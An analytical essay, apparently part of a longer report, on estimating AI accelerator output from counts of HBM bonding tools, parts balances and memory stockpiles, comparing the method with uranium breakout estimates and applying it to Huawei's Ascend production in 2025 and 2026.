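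The work per unit is easier to establish for an accelerator than for enriched uranium, where it depends on how much uranium-235 is left in the tails. An accelerator's design determines how many dies the packaging tools must place, and an inspector could check that number by opening an accelerator.

A threshold quantity is harder to set for accelerators than for uranium. Analysts disagree about how much weapon-grade uranium a weapon takes, but they agree that there is a minimum. Accelerators have no such minimum, because each one adds some computing power. Negotiators would have to choose a ceiling, which an analyst could then divide by annual output to get a time comparable to breakout time.

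Stockpiles shorten that time, just as a stockpile of enriched uranium shortens breakout time. A plant that already has finished HBM stacks can assemble accelerators from them without using a stacking tool.

### Output depends on the slowest step

Separative work adds up across centrifuges of any model, but with packaging tools, addition works only for tools that do the same job. Memory dies go through several steps on the way to a finished accelerator. Workers make connections through them, stack them, test the stacks, place them beside the logic dies and attach the whole assembly to a substrate. Spare bonders can't make up for a shortage of testers, so the step with the least capacity sets the output of the whole line:

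output = the minimum over steps of (tools × effective tool rate × share used for accelerators ÷ operations per accelerator)

An operation is one thing a tool does to a product, such as placing a die. The effective tool rate is the verified good output divided by the number of tools and by the time they were installed. If ten bonders made 1.75 million good 12-die stacks in a year, they made 21 million good placements in 87,600 tool-hours, or about 240 an hour for each bonder.

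Because the rate is based on good output, it already reflects breakdowns, idle shifts and scrap. An analyst who subtracted another 20 percent for scrap would count it twice, as the Iranian breakout study did with the IR-1's inefficiency. The analyst has to multiply by the share of the tools' work that went to accelerators only if the rate covers everything the tools made, because a rate for accelerator work alone already includes that share.

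### One bonder, worked through

Without verified output, an analyst has to estimate the rate from assumptions. Suppose a bonder places 500 dies an hour, each HBM stack has 12 memory dies, and each accelerator has 8 stacks. One accelerator then takes 96 placements. These inputs and the percentages below are invented, although 500 an hour is the bottom of the range Patel gave for advanced thermocompression bonders in 2022.

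| Assumption added | Accelerators per bonder per year |
|---|---|
| 500 placements an hour, every hour of the year | 45,625 |
| The bonder runs 60 percent of the time | 27,375 |
| 80 percent of its work ends up in good products | 21,900 |
| Half of its work is for other products | 10,950 |

In the formula, the effective tool rate is 500 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 240 an hour, and the output is 240 × 8,760 × 0.5 ÷ 96.

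The last line is the one to use for forecasting this year's production, but an estimate of the most the plant could make should stop at 21,900, because the owner could put the bonder on accelerators full time. The same distinction applied to Iran's idle centrifuges.

Now put 20 of these bonders in a line with two other steps, again with invented figures:

| Step | Tools | Accelerators per tool per year | Accelerators the step can support |
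|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking memory dies | 20 | 10,950 | 219,000 |
| Placing stacks and logic dies on the interposer | 5 | 30,000 | 150,000 |
| Final testing | 30 | 6,000 | 180,000 |

The line can make 150,000 accelerators a year. Ten more bonders would raise the first row to 328,500 but would not increase output, while one more placement tool would add 30,000 accelerators a year. An inspector who counted only the existing bonders would overestimate the plant's output by almost half.

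The slowest step may come before the bonders. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) reported that the main obstacle to turning ordinary memory production into HBM was the equipment for through-silicon vias, the vertical connections that carry power and signals from one die to the next. The industry had begun to quote HBM capacity in terms of that equipment. But the slowest step can change. In July 2026 South Korea's Hanmi Semiconductor, the largest maker of HBM bonders, warned that demand for its machines could exceed supply from 2027, according to *Hanmi Semiconductor speeds up HBM tool output and plants US flag* (Hsiao, 2026). Hanmi has an interest in customers ordering early, but its warning is a reason to check each year which step is slowest.

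The steps may also happen in different factories or countries. SK hynix stacks memory in South Korea, and another company may assemble the accelerator. A country that imports finished stacks may have no stacking tools to count. Its capacity then depends on the later steps and its supply of stacks.

### Design changes and yield

A new product can change the result without any change in the tools. The HBM4 standard allows stacks of 4 to 16 memory dies, according to Eitan, in *Thermocompression Bonding with Active Oxide Removal*, a white paper from the Singapore-based bonder maker ASMPT. With 8 stacks per accelerator and the other inputs unchanged, the same bonder supports these numbers:

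| Dies per stack | Placements per accelerator | Accelerators per bonder per year |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64 | 16,425 |
| 12 | 96 | 10,950 |
| 16 | 128 | about 8,200 |

An analyst who kept assuming 12 dies per accelerator after a plant had moved to 16 would overestimate the number of accelerators it produced by a third. Each accelerator would probably have more memory, so the smaller number wouldn't necessarily be able to do less in total. Centrifuge estimates don't have this problem, because a kilogram of 90 percent enriched uranium is the same whichever machine produced it.

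Taller stacks also tend to have lower yields. Patel and colleagues use a simple rule to estimate the yield: raise the success rate of one bond to the power of the number of bonds in the stack. If each bond succeeds 99 percent of the time, the yield is 92 percent for an 8-die stack, 89 percent for 12 dies, and 85 percent for 16. (They print 87 percent for 12 dies, slightly lower than their rule gives.) They add that the rule is too simple, because small misalignments that are harmless in a few layers can add up to a defect in a tall stack.

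If stacking caused all the losses, the 80 percent yield in the worked example would correspond to a success rate of a little over 98 percent per bond. Using one overall yield for the line, and revising it when the product changes, is safer than multiplying separate guesses for every step.

### How fast a bonder really works

The rate of 500 placements an hour is the weakest of the example's inputs that published sources might supply. No current rate for stacking HBM4 appears to be public. Patel's range is from 2022 and covers advanced bonders in general, whose rates vary widely.

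*TCB Process Options to Achieve the Lowest Cost* (2016), an older conference presentation by the bonder maker Kulicke & Soffa, explains some of the variation. It lists a "sprint" rate of 3,000 dies an hour for a machine with two bonding heads, but the production processes it describes ran at roughly 900 to 1,250. In one of them, the head spent 71 percent of each cycle heating up and cooling down, and the rest moving, aligning and handling parts. A specification based on how fast the head can move will therefore greatly overstate how many dies it can bond.

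A tool's throughput can depend as much on the process as on the machine. Kulicke & Soffa raised the rate of a two-head process by 40 percent, from 1,236 to 1,726 dies an hour, by picking up each die at 150 degrees Celsius instead of 80, so the head had less cooling to do. A plant could make that kind of change without buying more tools, so an inspector's tool count would not reveal it.

Memory makers also use their bonders differently. Samsung and Micron place a film between the dies, and the bonder forms the joints one layer at a time. SK hynix stacks the dies and then melts all the joints in a single heating step. Eitan lists lower throughput as a drawback of the film method, and Patel and colleagues call SK hynix's method far more productive. Fifty bonders at SK hynix could therefore make more stacks than fifty of the same model at Micron.

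The estimate also depends on what counts as one tool. Hanmi developed a two-head bonder in 2017 that roughly doubled productivity, according to *한미반도체, SK하이닉스서 감사패…HBM 10년 동맹 인정*, an article by 이 for the Korean news agency Newspim. *HANMI*, a page by the distributor DKSH, lists models with four heads and "quadruple (4x) productivity", but doesn't name the machine used for comparison. If the 500 placements in the worked example came from a single head, a four-head machine would support 43,800 accelerators a year instead of 10,950. Inspectors would do better to count heads, because counting four-head and single-head bonders alike would be like counting IR-6 centrifuges as IR-1s.

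### Why the IR-1's shortfall is the wrong discount

The average IR-1 produced about a quarter of its nominal capacity in 2009, but that doesn't justify dividing a bonder's specification by four as a precaution. The worked example gives a similar ratio, 45,625 to 10,950, only because of the percentages chosen for it.

The IR-1 did badly for reasons that don't carry over to packaging tools. Iran had an old design, some defective parts and no supplier to call for repairs. A memory maker buys a commercial product with specifications, and the supplier's engineers help install and run it. According to Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Semitek Opens Technology Center Next to SK Hynix*, Hanmi's competitor Hanwha Semitech opened a service centre beside SK hynix's Icheon site in May 2025 and stationed its bonder specialists there. Kulicke & Soffa also claims in its presentation that it could predict a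 customer's production rate with a model before the process ran, and use machine logs to find out why a bonder was slower than expected. Outside observers had no comparable model or logs for the IR-1.

Suppliers can withdraw their service. In April 2025, during a dispute over SK hynix's purchases from Hanwha, Hanmi withdrew around 60 engineers from SK hynix. Patel and colleagues thought that without them, SK hynix would within months, if not weeks, have been unable to ship its main products. This is a single forecast, and the dispute ended before anyone could test it. If it is roughly right, an estimate should assume much less running time for a plant without access to its suppliers than for one with their engineers nearby.

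Tools may have more downtime at some Chinese producers. Patel and colleagues say that the memory maker CXMT holds a large stockpile of tools as protection against export controls, and that two of Huawei's HBM partners are restricted from buying equipment with American content. An analyst estimating these companies' output would have reason to assume this, but should look for evidence of how much downtime to add rather than infer it from IR-1 centrifuges at Natanz.

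### What is public about tool numbers

Most public information on bonders concerns orders. The best-documented ones for HBM are these:

| Buyer and supplier | Reported | Tools | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung from SEMES | June 2024 | Nearly 100 in a year | Not given |
| SK hynix from Hanmi | June 2024 | Not given | 150 billion won |
| Micron from Hanmi | April 2025 | About 50 | Not given |
| SK hynix from Hanwha | March to May 2025 | Not given | 80.5 billion won |
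| SK hynix from Hanmi | May 2025 | About 15, estimated from the value | 42.8 billion won |
| SK hynix from ASMPT | December 2025 | 7, with two heads each | About 30 billion won |
| SK hynix from Hanmi | June 2026 | About 15, estimated from the value | 44.2 billion won |

The figure for SEMES, a Samsung subsidiary, comes from industry sources cited in TrendForce's *Rising HBM Production by Samsung and SK Hynix Energizes Korea's TC Bonder* (2024). For Micron, *The TC Bonder Drama* (Wang, 2025) repeats a report in the Korean outlet The Elec, which expected Micron to order another 20 to 30 later that year. The ASMPT order also comes from The Elec, via TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Places HBM4 TC Bonder Order With ASMPT* (2025). None of these is an official count. Suppliers sometimes state a number themselves, as in I-Connect007's *ASMPT Wins New Orders for Nineteen Chip-to-Substrate TCB Tools*,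 but those 19 tools were for logic chips.

Tracking a single supplier will miss machines. Samsung has also bought bonders from the Japanese companies Toray and Shinkawa, and TrendForce reported that Micron was buying from Shinkawa as well as Hanmi. Chinese equipment makers are expanding too, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *AI reshapes back-end equipment*, and a count based on Korean stock-exchange filings would miss their sales.

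Suppliers' own totals have the opposite problem, because they include tools that do other work. ASMPT's *FIREBIRD Series* gives more than 500 installations in mass production for the company's main family of bonders, without separating memory from logic. Users can reconfigure these machines for different kinds of substrate. In 2022 Intel had nearly 300 bonders and was building a plant in Malaysia that would double that number. Patel noted that Intel could use the same tool for standard and advanced packages. Adding Intel's total to ASMPT's might also count some machines twice.

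Memory and logic packaging increasingly use the same kind of tool, the thermocompression bonder. Hanmi has been supplying bonders for joining logic dies and HBM stacks since late 2025, according to *한미반도체, HBM TC본더 넘어 2.5D 패키징 공략 본격화* (조, 2026). These machines belong to a later step in the formula than those that stack memory, so an inspector would have to record what each bonder was doing.

The whole market for thermocompression bonders is small enough to count. The research firm Yole Group estimated in *Advanced packaging is the engine driving back‑end equipment growth* that sales would come to about $542 million in 2025. At $1.25 million to $1.95 million each, that would buy roughly 280 to 430 machines for all uses worldwide, compared with the more than 20,000 centrifuges that Iran alone had.

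Each counting error matters more when there are few machines. In a year, one IR-6 centrifuge does about a thousandth of the enrichment work needed to produce a single weapon from natural uranium, so it hardly mattered that two groups of analysts differed by 82 machines at Fordow. In the worked example, missing ten bonders would mean overlooking the capacity to make about 110,000 accelerators a year.

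### Estimating tools from a contract's value

When the number of tools in an order is unpublished, analysts can estimate it by dividing the order's value by the typical price of a tool. Hanmi's filing for a June 2026 order gave the value, 44.2 billion won, and the delivery deadline. The Korea Times (2026) reported that a bonder typically costs about 3 billion won and that the order therefore probably covered 15. Hong (2026), in *Hanmi Semiconductor wins 44.2 billion won HBM4 bonder order*, did the same division and got 14 to 15. TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Places 44.2bn Won TC Bonder Order with Hanmi* (2026) repeated another newspaper's estimate of 15, also at 3 billion won each.

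The three articles look like confirmation, but they share one assumed price, much as two of the estimates in Pollack's IR-1 average shared one source. Other published prices give quite different numbers for the same contract:

| Assumed price per bonder | Bonders in a 44.2 billion won order |
|---|---|
| 2 billion won | 22 |
| 2.4 billion won | 18 |
| 3 billion won | 15 |
| 4 billion won | 11 |

ASMPT's two-head machines reportedly cost SK hynix about 4 billion won each. The 2.4 billion figure is what a 3 billion won bonder would have cost before Hanmi reportedly raised SK hynix's prices by 25 to 28 percent in spring 2025. The lowest price follows from a TrendForce article that put hybrid bonders, a newer kind of machine, at about 4 billion won and repeated a claim that they cost more than twice as much as thermocompression bonders. Those two statements came from different outlets and may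 be inconsistent. For a Hanmi machine in 2026, 3 billion won is the most plausible of the four prices, but it is still a guess because the contract is confidential.

Price changes cause larger errors when an analyst adds up orders over several years. By June 2024 SK hynix had ordered bonders worth 358.7 billion won from Hanmi, according to a broker's note in Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor, Steady Orders for HBM TC Bonder*. That is about 120 machines at 3 billion won each, or about 150 at 2.4 billion. Newspim's article puts ten years of Hanmi's sales to SK hynix at about 600 billion won, which would buy 200 machines at today's price of 3 billion won. But that total includes other equipment, which inflates the estimate, and probably some older, cheaper bonders, which would lower it.

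A price from one supplier may not apply to another either. If SEMES had sold its hundred or so bonders for 3 billion won each, it would have taken in about 300 billion won. Its bonder sales were around 100 billion won in 2023, and its target for all of 2024 was just over 250 billion. The periods don't match exactly, but Samsung was probably paying less per machine than SK hynix.

A contract can also cover maintenance as well as machines. Wang reports that Hanmi began charging SK hynix for maintenance that had been free. If a tenth of the June 2026 contract had been for service, the remaining 39.8 billion won would have bought 13 bonders. Nothing suggests that the contract included service, but we couldn't tell from the filing's total.

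An accurate count of machines may still include some that aren't in use. Hanwha's contracts were worth 80.5 billion won by May 2025, or about 27 bonders at 3 billion each, and the company said some had already begun full-scale operation. In December, TrendForce reported, in a passage about HBM4, that SK hynix wasn't using Hanwha's bonders. They may have been used for an earlier generation, but an analyst who added them to SK hynix's HBM4 capacity would have repeated the error of counting Iran's idle IR-2ms as working machines.

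The evidence on ASMPT's bonders is more confusing. Patel and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that a batch ordered the previous autumn did not work for SK hynix's 12-die HBM3E stacks. Four months later, TrendForce repeated a statement by SK hynix that ASMPT's tools had helped it mass-produce the same product. ASMPT may have fixed the tools by then, or one account may be wrong. These dozens of machines contributed either nothing or a great deal in mid-2025, depending on which explanation is right.

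Expected orders are even weaker evidence. According to the December article, SK hynix would probably order about 100 bonders from several suppliers in March 2026. Hanmi's first-quarter sales to all customers were 50.9 billion won, enough for about 17 bonders. This doesn't disprove the forecast, because SK hynix could have ordered from other suppliers or for later delivery. But anyone who had already added 100 bonders to SK hynix's total might have counted machines that didn't exist.

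### The missing effective tool rate

To calculate an effective tool rate, an analyst needs a production line whose tool count and output are both known. SK hynix's HBM4 production comes closest. According to TrendForce, the company was using about 50 bonders for HBM4 in December 2025, roughly half of them from ASMPT, but the number of good stacks made with them does not appear to be public. No other HBM line seems to have public figures for both.

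SK hynix's other production figures can't supply the missing information. TrendForce puts the company's capacity at about 550,000 memory wafers a month, but that covers all its memory, most of which doesn't go through a bonder in the same way or at all. SK hynix's new M15X plant at Cheongju was due to start at 40,000 wafers a month in the second half of 2026. To estimate the number of HBM stacks from wafer figures, an analyst would need the share of wafers used for HBM, the number of good dies on each wafer and the stacking yield.

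The count of 50 bonders can still be used to calculate an upper limit on output. At Patel's 500 to 1,000 placements an hour, running all year without failure, they would make between 18 and 37 million 12-die stacks, enough for 2.3 to 4.6 million accelerators with 8 stacks each. The factor of two comes entirely from the hourly range, and real output would be lower by an unknown amount. Analysts of Iran had the same problem before they got production data from Natanz, and a packaging estimate would need similar data from at least one packaging line.

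### When the counted tool changes

Hybrid bonding could make a count of thermocompression bonders obsolete. It joins the copper contacts of two dies directly, without solder bumps, so more dies fit into a stack of the same height. It also requires different machines, as Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding* points out.

Memory makers have been slow to adopt hybrid bonding. According to TrendForce, Samsung was at one point expected to use it in HBM4 and SK hynix in the following version, HBM4E. Then the industry's standards body raised the height limit for a stack from 720 to 775 microns, which left room for 16 dies with ordinary bumps, so HBM4 kept them. Yole Group expected most producers to add hybrid bonding one generation later. Yu (2026), in *SK hynix hybrid bonding push signals next phase of HBM packaging race*, reported in July that SK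 hynix was still preparing the technology for its next generation of memory. Hanwha was showing a hybrid bonder to customers in September, according to 조 (2026), in *한화세미텍, 차세대 패키징 승부…FOPLP 장비 첫 공개*.

In October 2025, TrendForce repeated an estimate that hybrid bonding would reach about half of HBM production by 2028, with a market of 2.8 trillion won. At 4 billion won per machine, that is 700 hybrid bonders. The date has slipped often, so 2028 may be optimistic, but an agreement on AI chips would presumably have to last longer than that.

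Suppose a plant makes half of its stacks with hybrid bonders, but inspectors count only the thermocompression bonders. If they divided the plant's total output by that count, each counted bonder would look twice as productive as it was. They might conclude that the plant had improved its process, or suspect it of bringing in stacks from elsewhere, when it had only bought another kind of machine. Iran's newer centrifuges were easier to account for because an analyst could add them to the same total at a higher rate. For packaging, inspectors would have to count every type of machine that can join dies in an HBM stack and use a separate rate for each.

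## Testing a packaging estimate against parts and stockpiles

A packaging plant can't make more accelerators than its parts allow, however many tools it owns. Each accelerator needs a fixed number of logic dies, a fixed number of HBM stacks and, in the common design, one interposer. Each part therefore sets its own ceiling:

accelerators ≤ the smallest of (logic dies ÷ dies per accelerator), (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per accelerator) and (interposers)

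Huawei's Ascend 910C, the company's most capable AI chip in 2025, has two logic dies and eight HBM stacks. A plant with 1 million dies, 2 million stacks and 400,000 interposers could make at most 250,000 910Cs, because the stacks would run out first.

The same arithmetic can test what a plant declares. In a parts balance, the parts received over a period should equal the parts shipped in products, plus scrap, plus the change in stock. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100,000 stacks, receives 800,000 and has 60,000 left at the end. It has used 840,000, enough for 105,000 accelerators like the 910C at eight stacks each. If the owner declares 90,000 accelerators, the scrap should include 15,000 failed packages containing the other 120,000 stacks.

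### Where the parts balance is weaker than the uranium balance

Parts are easier to account for than uranium because the design fixes how many go into each product, but scrap is much harder to verify. Centrifuges don't destroy uranium-235, so any that is missing from the product must be in the tails, the cold traps or the dump tanks, where inspectors can weigh and sample it. Inspectors can learn little from a crushed accelerator about whether it ever worked. In the example, the declared scrap implies that 14 percent of packages failed, which would not look suspicious in a difficult process. But if only 5,000 had failed, the owner could have removed 10,000 good accelerators and called them scrap.

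Checking a second part would not expose this, because 15,000 hidden accelerators would contain as many logic dies (30,000) and stacks (120,000) as 15,000 failed packages. FAS's calculation of the tails at Natanz had a similar weakness.

Both balances also depend on knowing everything that came in. A secret supply of uranium would invalidate the first, and the second is vulnerable to unrecorded supply because HBM stacks and logic dies are ordinary commercial goods with many buyers. They can also enter a country inside other products. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, report that some intermediaries ship partly assembled modules to China, where companies can remove the HBM and put it on Chinese chips. The HBM stacks in such a module would not be counted if customs recorded only the module.

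### The estimate for Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei offers the best public example of a parts balance, because it built up large stocks of foreign parts before American export controls cut off the supply. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (September 2025), estimated Huawei's output from those stocks and from what Chinese factories could add.

Patel and colleagues began with logic dies. Huawei had received more than 2.9 million from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, in violation of export controls. Each 910C uses two dies, so those would make about 1.45 million 910Cs. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to produce enough dies in 2025 for another 1 million 910Cs and almost 500,000 of the older 910B.

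The second part was high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The United States announced controls on HBM on December 2, 2024, but did not require full compliance until December 31. Between those dates, Samsung shipped 7 million of the 11.4 million stacks it supplied directly to China. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each.

For 2026 they expected most of the foreign memory to be gone. Huawei would then depend on CXMT, China's main producer of ordinary memory, which they thought could make about 2 million HBM stacks that year. These are the ceilings that follow:

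| Supply | Parts | Ascend 910Cs at most |
|---|---|---|
| Dies from TSMC | Over 2.9 million | About 1.45 million |
| Stockpiled foreign HBM | About 13 million stacks | About 1.6 million |
| Advanced logic capacity in 2026 | All of it used for Ascend | Over 5 million |
| CXMT's HBM in 2026 | About 2 million stacks | 250,000 |

Patel and colleagues gave the last figure as 250,000 to 300,000. Two million stacks make 250,000 chips if none fail, so the top of their range would take about 2.4 million. At either end of that range, an analyst who looked only at logic dies in 2026 would have overestimated output by a factor of more than 15.

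They put actual output at 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. The 910B has one logic die, compared with two in the 910C, and half as much memory, so the chips from both years contain roughly 2 million logic dies. TSMC's deliveries alone could have supplied that many.

The memory figures are harder to reconcile. The 2025 units contain about 5.8 million stacks, less than half the stockpile, yet Patel and colleagues expected the foreign HBM to run out by the end of the year. Output in 2024, failed packages and sales to other Chinese chip companies could explain the difference, but how much each contributed matters a great deal for 2026.

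### What was left of the stockpile

The research institute Epoch AI did this subtraction in a 2026 analysis of Huawei's output. It started from the same 13 million stacks, of 16 gigabytes each, and assumed that 80 percent went to Huawei and that 80 percent of packages worked. Converted from gigabytes into stacks, the calculation runs:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Stockpile at the end of 2024 | 13 million stacks |
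| Huawei's share, at 80 percent | 10.4 million stacks |
| Used for 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs | 7.6 million stacks |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 million stacks |
| Further 910Cs, at ten stacks each including failures | 280,000 |

The number of 910Cs Huawei could still make is the difference between two larger numbers, so it is sensitive to the assumed packaging yield and the assumed share of the stockpile that Huawei received. SWU figures are similarly sensitive to the assumed tails assay. Neither the yield nor the share comes from a published record. If Huawei received 90 percent of the stockpile, it could make 410,000 more 910Cs, but if it received 70 percent, it could make only 150,000 more. Changing the packaging yield by ten percentage points has almost the same effect.

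Epoch AI then added memory that Huawei may have smuggled in during 2025. If Huawei used that memory in 2025, it would have saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 910Cs, bringing the total for 2026 to 430,000.

### What a bonder count would have shown

In 2025 a count of stacking bonders in China would have been almost useless for estimating Ascend output, because Samsung had already done most of the stacking in its own factories. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT was devoting only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025. An inspector who found no working HBM line in China and concluded that the country could not make accelerators would have missed about 800,000 of them.

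The stockpile replaced surprisingly few machines. At the invented rate from the earlier worked example, 240 good placements an hour, one bonder makes about 2.1 million placements a year. If the 13 million stacks had eight memory dies each, as most of Samsung's did, they required 104 million placements, which would take about 50 bonders a year. The stacks in Huawei's 2025 output would take about 22 bonders a year. Like Iran's 60 percent uranium, the stacks had already been through most of their processing before the estimate's starting point.

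By contrast, a tool count overestimates output when a country has bonders but lacks good dies to put in them. CXMT's expected 2 million stacks would keep only about eight such bonders busy. If CXMT and its partners had 50, a tool count would suggest 13 million stacks a year. Nobody seems to have published the real number. The low estimate for CXMT was based on its wafers and yields. Patel and colleagues considered the restricted bonders from Hanmi "not that instrumental", because Chinese companies could run older machines more slowly without adding much to the cost.

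Wang and colleagues explain why the dies were scarce. They estimate that CXMT's HBM dies have a yield of about 35 percent before stacking and that stacking has a yield of about 70 percent, for an overall yield of about 25 percent. CXMT would therefore have to make about 33 dies for each good 8-die stack. A bonder handles only the dies that pass the first test, so even a perfect record of its work would show only the 30 percent lost in stacking, not the larger loss before it.

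An inspector would also have to visit several companies' factories because, according to Patel and colleagues, CXMT makes the memory wafers but packaging firms such as JCET and Tongfu are building capacity to stack them. Sales records are a poor substitute for visits. Epoch AI notes that China's share of sales at Besi, the leading maker of one kind of hybrid bonder, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter, but calls this a noisy signal. Huawei is also introducing hybrid bonding in its phone chips, so some of those machines may not be used for accelerators.

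Counts of the tools used in later steps are more informative. Huawei still had to place its stockpiled memory stacks next to the logic dies and attach them to a substrate, so a count of the machines that do this work would have given an upper limit on its 2025 output. No public count of those machines in China appears to exist either.

### Rival figures for 2025

The American government's figure was much lower than SemiAnalysis's. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make just 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Three months later Patel and colleagues called the figure "significantly off the mark".

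| Estimate for 2025 | Ascend chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | 200,000 or fewer | Not published |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | Stocks of dies and HBM, plus SMIC's production |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | Its own model |
| Nvidia | 1 million | Estimates by outside groups |

Part of the gap may come from how Kessler defined capacity. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes him as saying that "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000". That figure could leave out accelerators that Huawei assembled from TSMC dies and Korean memory. If he meant to exclude them, it might have been a fair estimate of what China could produce without foreign parts, but it was a bad guide to how many accelerators Huawei would have. The JCPOA's one-year breakout time caused similar confusion.

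Definitions probably don't explain the whole difference. Patel and colleagues thought that SMIC alone was making enough logic dies for over a million Ascend chips in 2025, so they evidently also put Chinese production higher.

Physical evidence supports the idea that Huawei was relying on stockpiled parts. The research firm TechInsights took a 910C apart and found components from TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix, according to a letter from the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2025). The letter also refers to nearly three million chips that TSMC made for a Huawei shell company, close to the SemiAnalysis figure. A teardown can't show how many accelerators were made, but it shows where the parts in one of them came from, which makes an estimate that ignores foreign parts hard to defend.

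The three estimates between 800,000 and 1 million are not independent. According to The Wire China's *Nvidia Uses The Specter of Huawei to Make Its Chip Exports Case* (2026), Nvidia's report contained no new modelling and took its numbers from other groups, including SemiAnalysis. Epoch's stockpile calculation starts from the same 13 million stacks as SemiAnalysis's. Nvidia also had a reason to make Huawei look strong, because it gave its estimate to the US government while arguing that it should be allowed to sell more chips in China.

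Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former official who helped design the American controls, used 800,000 in a report. The Wire China puts that figure at the high end of several estimates. About 800,000 is still the best-supported figure for 2025, because there are enough known parts for that many and no one has published a calculation that leads to 200,000.

### Output in 2026

The forecasts for 2026 were even further apart. In December 2025 the United States decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. The House Select Committee on China's letter cites a press report that officials had considered estimates putting Huawei's 2026 capacity at "a few million" 910Cs. Six months earlier the Commerce Department had put the 2025 figure at 200,000 or less. For 2026, Patel and colleagues expected 250,000 to 300,000 with Chinese memory alone, and fewer than 1 million unless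 Huawei obtained more foreign HBM.

Epoch AI arrived at a median of 1.5 million by adding up the memory sources:

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | A slower type, not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and the smaller XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Epoch and SemiAnalysis give similar estimates of the number of chips that could be made with Chinese HBM, at 240,000 and 250,000 to 300,000 respectively. The version of the 950DT in Epoch's model has four HBM stacks, so 240,000 chips contain fewer than 1 million stacks, about half of what SemiAnalysis had expected from CXMT. The chip estimates are still close because the new design uses fewer stacks per chip.

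The largest difference is the 950PR. Huawei designed it around memory that probably resembles the LPDDR used in phones, which CXMT was already making in quantity. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory and dismissed it as unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei used it anyway and sold the 950PR mainly for prefill, the stage in which a model processes a user's request and memory speed matters less. A ceiling based on HBM doesn't apply to this chip, so a parts balance would stay valid only if an inspector noticed that half of the accelerators no longer contained the part being counted.

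Counting units also hides how much weaker some of them are. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C. Epoch AI estimates that all 1.5 million chips together equal about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, which first shipped in 2022.

#### CXMT's slow start

For Chinese HBM, Epoch AI relied on the wafer figures in Wang and colleagues, who expected CXMT to go from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to nearly 30,000 at the end of 2026. Multiplying 30,000 by twelve would overstate output for 2026, because CXMT might reach that rate only in December. Epoch treated both figures as year-end rates and allowed five months for a wafer to become a finished accelerator. Together these two adjustments cut its estimate of Huawei's output with Chinese HBM by three quarters.

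Later reports suggest that even the reduced estimate may have been too high. In early September, CXMT was reported to have begun trial production of HBM3E, a more advanced type, with mass production possible in 2027 (Tom's Hardware, *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*). In late October, two people familiar with the plans told Reuters that only 20 to 30 percent of the output was usable, compared with about 70 percent at SK hynix. According to the same story, carried by The Standard as *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, CXMT expected to start limited production within two months. Those yields are close to the 25 percent that Wang and colleagues had modelled in June for an older type of HBM, though they had expected HBM3E yields to be lower.

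Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported on November 25 that no Chinese manufacturer was yet producing HBM in volume. Epoch's 240,000 chips would have required almost a million good Chinese stacks by the end of the year. Without those stacks or a replacement for them, the total would fall to about 1.26 million. But Huawei was shipping chips with HBM under its own brand without naming the manufacturer, so the memory may have come from a Chinese company, smuggling or the remaining stockpile.

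#### Prices and shortages

Rising prices also suggested that memory was scarce. In September Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan for a 950DT card, 20 to 50 percent above the price two months earlier, according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*. The 910C had risen from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000, and the 950PR from roughly 60,000 to more than 80,000. Huawei also acknowledged at its annual conference that it could not meet demand, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026).

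A shortage isn't enough to estimate output, because prices could rise at an output of 300,000 or 1.5 million if demand were high enough. Rising prices are still evidence against the idea that Huawei was about to make several million 910Cs, and nothing published since December 2025 supports that forecast.

The range of products on sale is more useful evidence. Huawei was mass-producing the 950PR in the first quarter, and buyers could still get 910Cs in September, though those boards might have been left over from 2025. This fits Epoch's account, in which Huawei replaced some HBM with other memory and still had foreign stacks to use. Patel and colleagues correctly identified HBM as the bottleneck and expected CXMT to be slow, but their figure of 250,000 to 300,000 now looks far too low as an estimate of Huawei's total output. They never meant it to cover smuggled memory, and they did not allow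 for a chip without HBM.

Epoch's estimate of 1.5 million units is probably the best for the year, though its margin of error is wide. No one has published an actual total. Epoch notes that its figure matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million units, but half of Epoch's total comes from a press report of Huawei's plan for the 950PR. The two figures may agree partly because both reflect Huawei's plans.

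### Inputs that outsiders cannot check

Almost every estimate of Ascend output depends on data that only the firms selling it can see. SemiAnalysis publishes its totals for dies and stacks but not the shipment records behind them, and it sells its models of the memory and accelerator markets. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) summarises an analysis of SMIC's wafer capacity and die yield that is on the company's own platform, where some analyses require a subscription. The Commerce Department has not explained its figure of 200,000, and Huawei does not say where its memory comes from.

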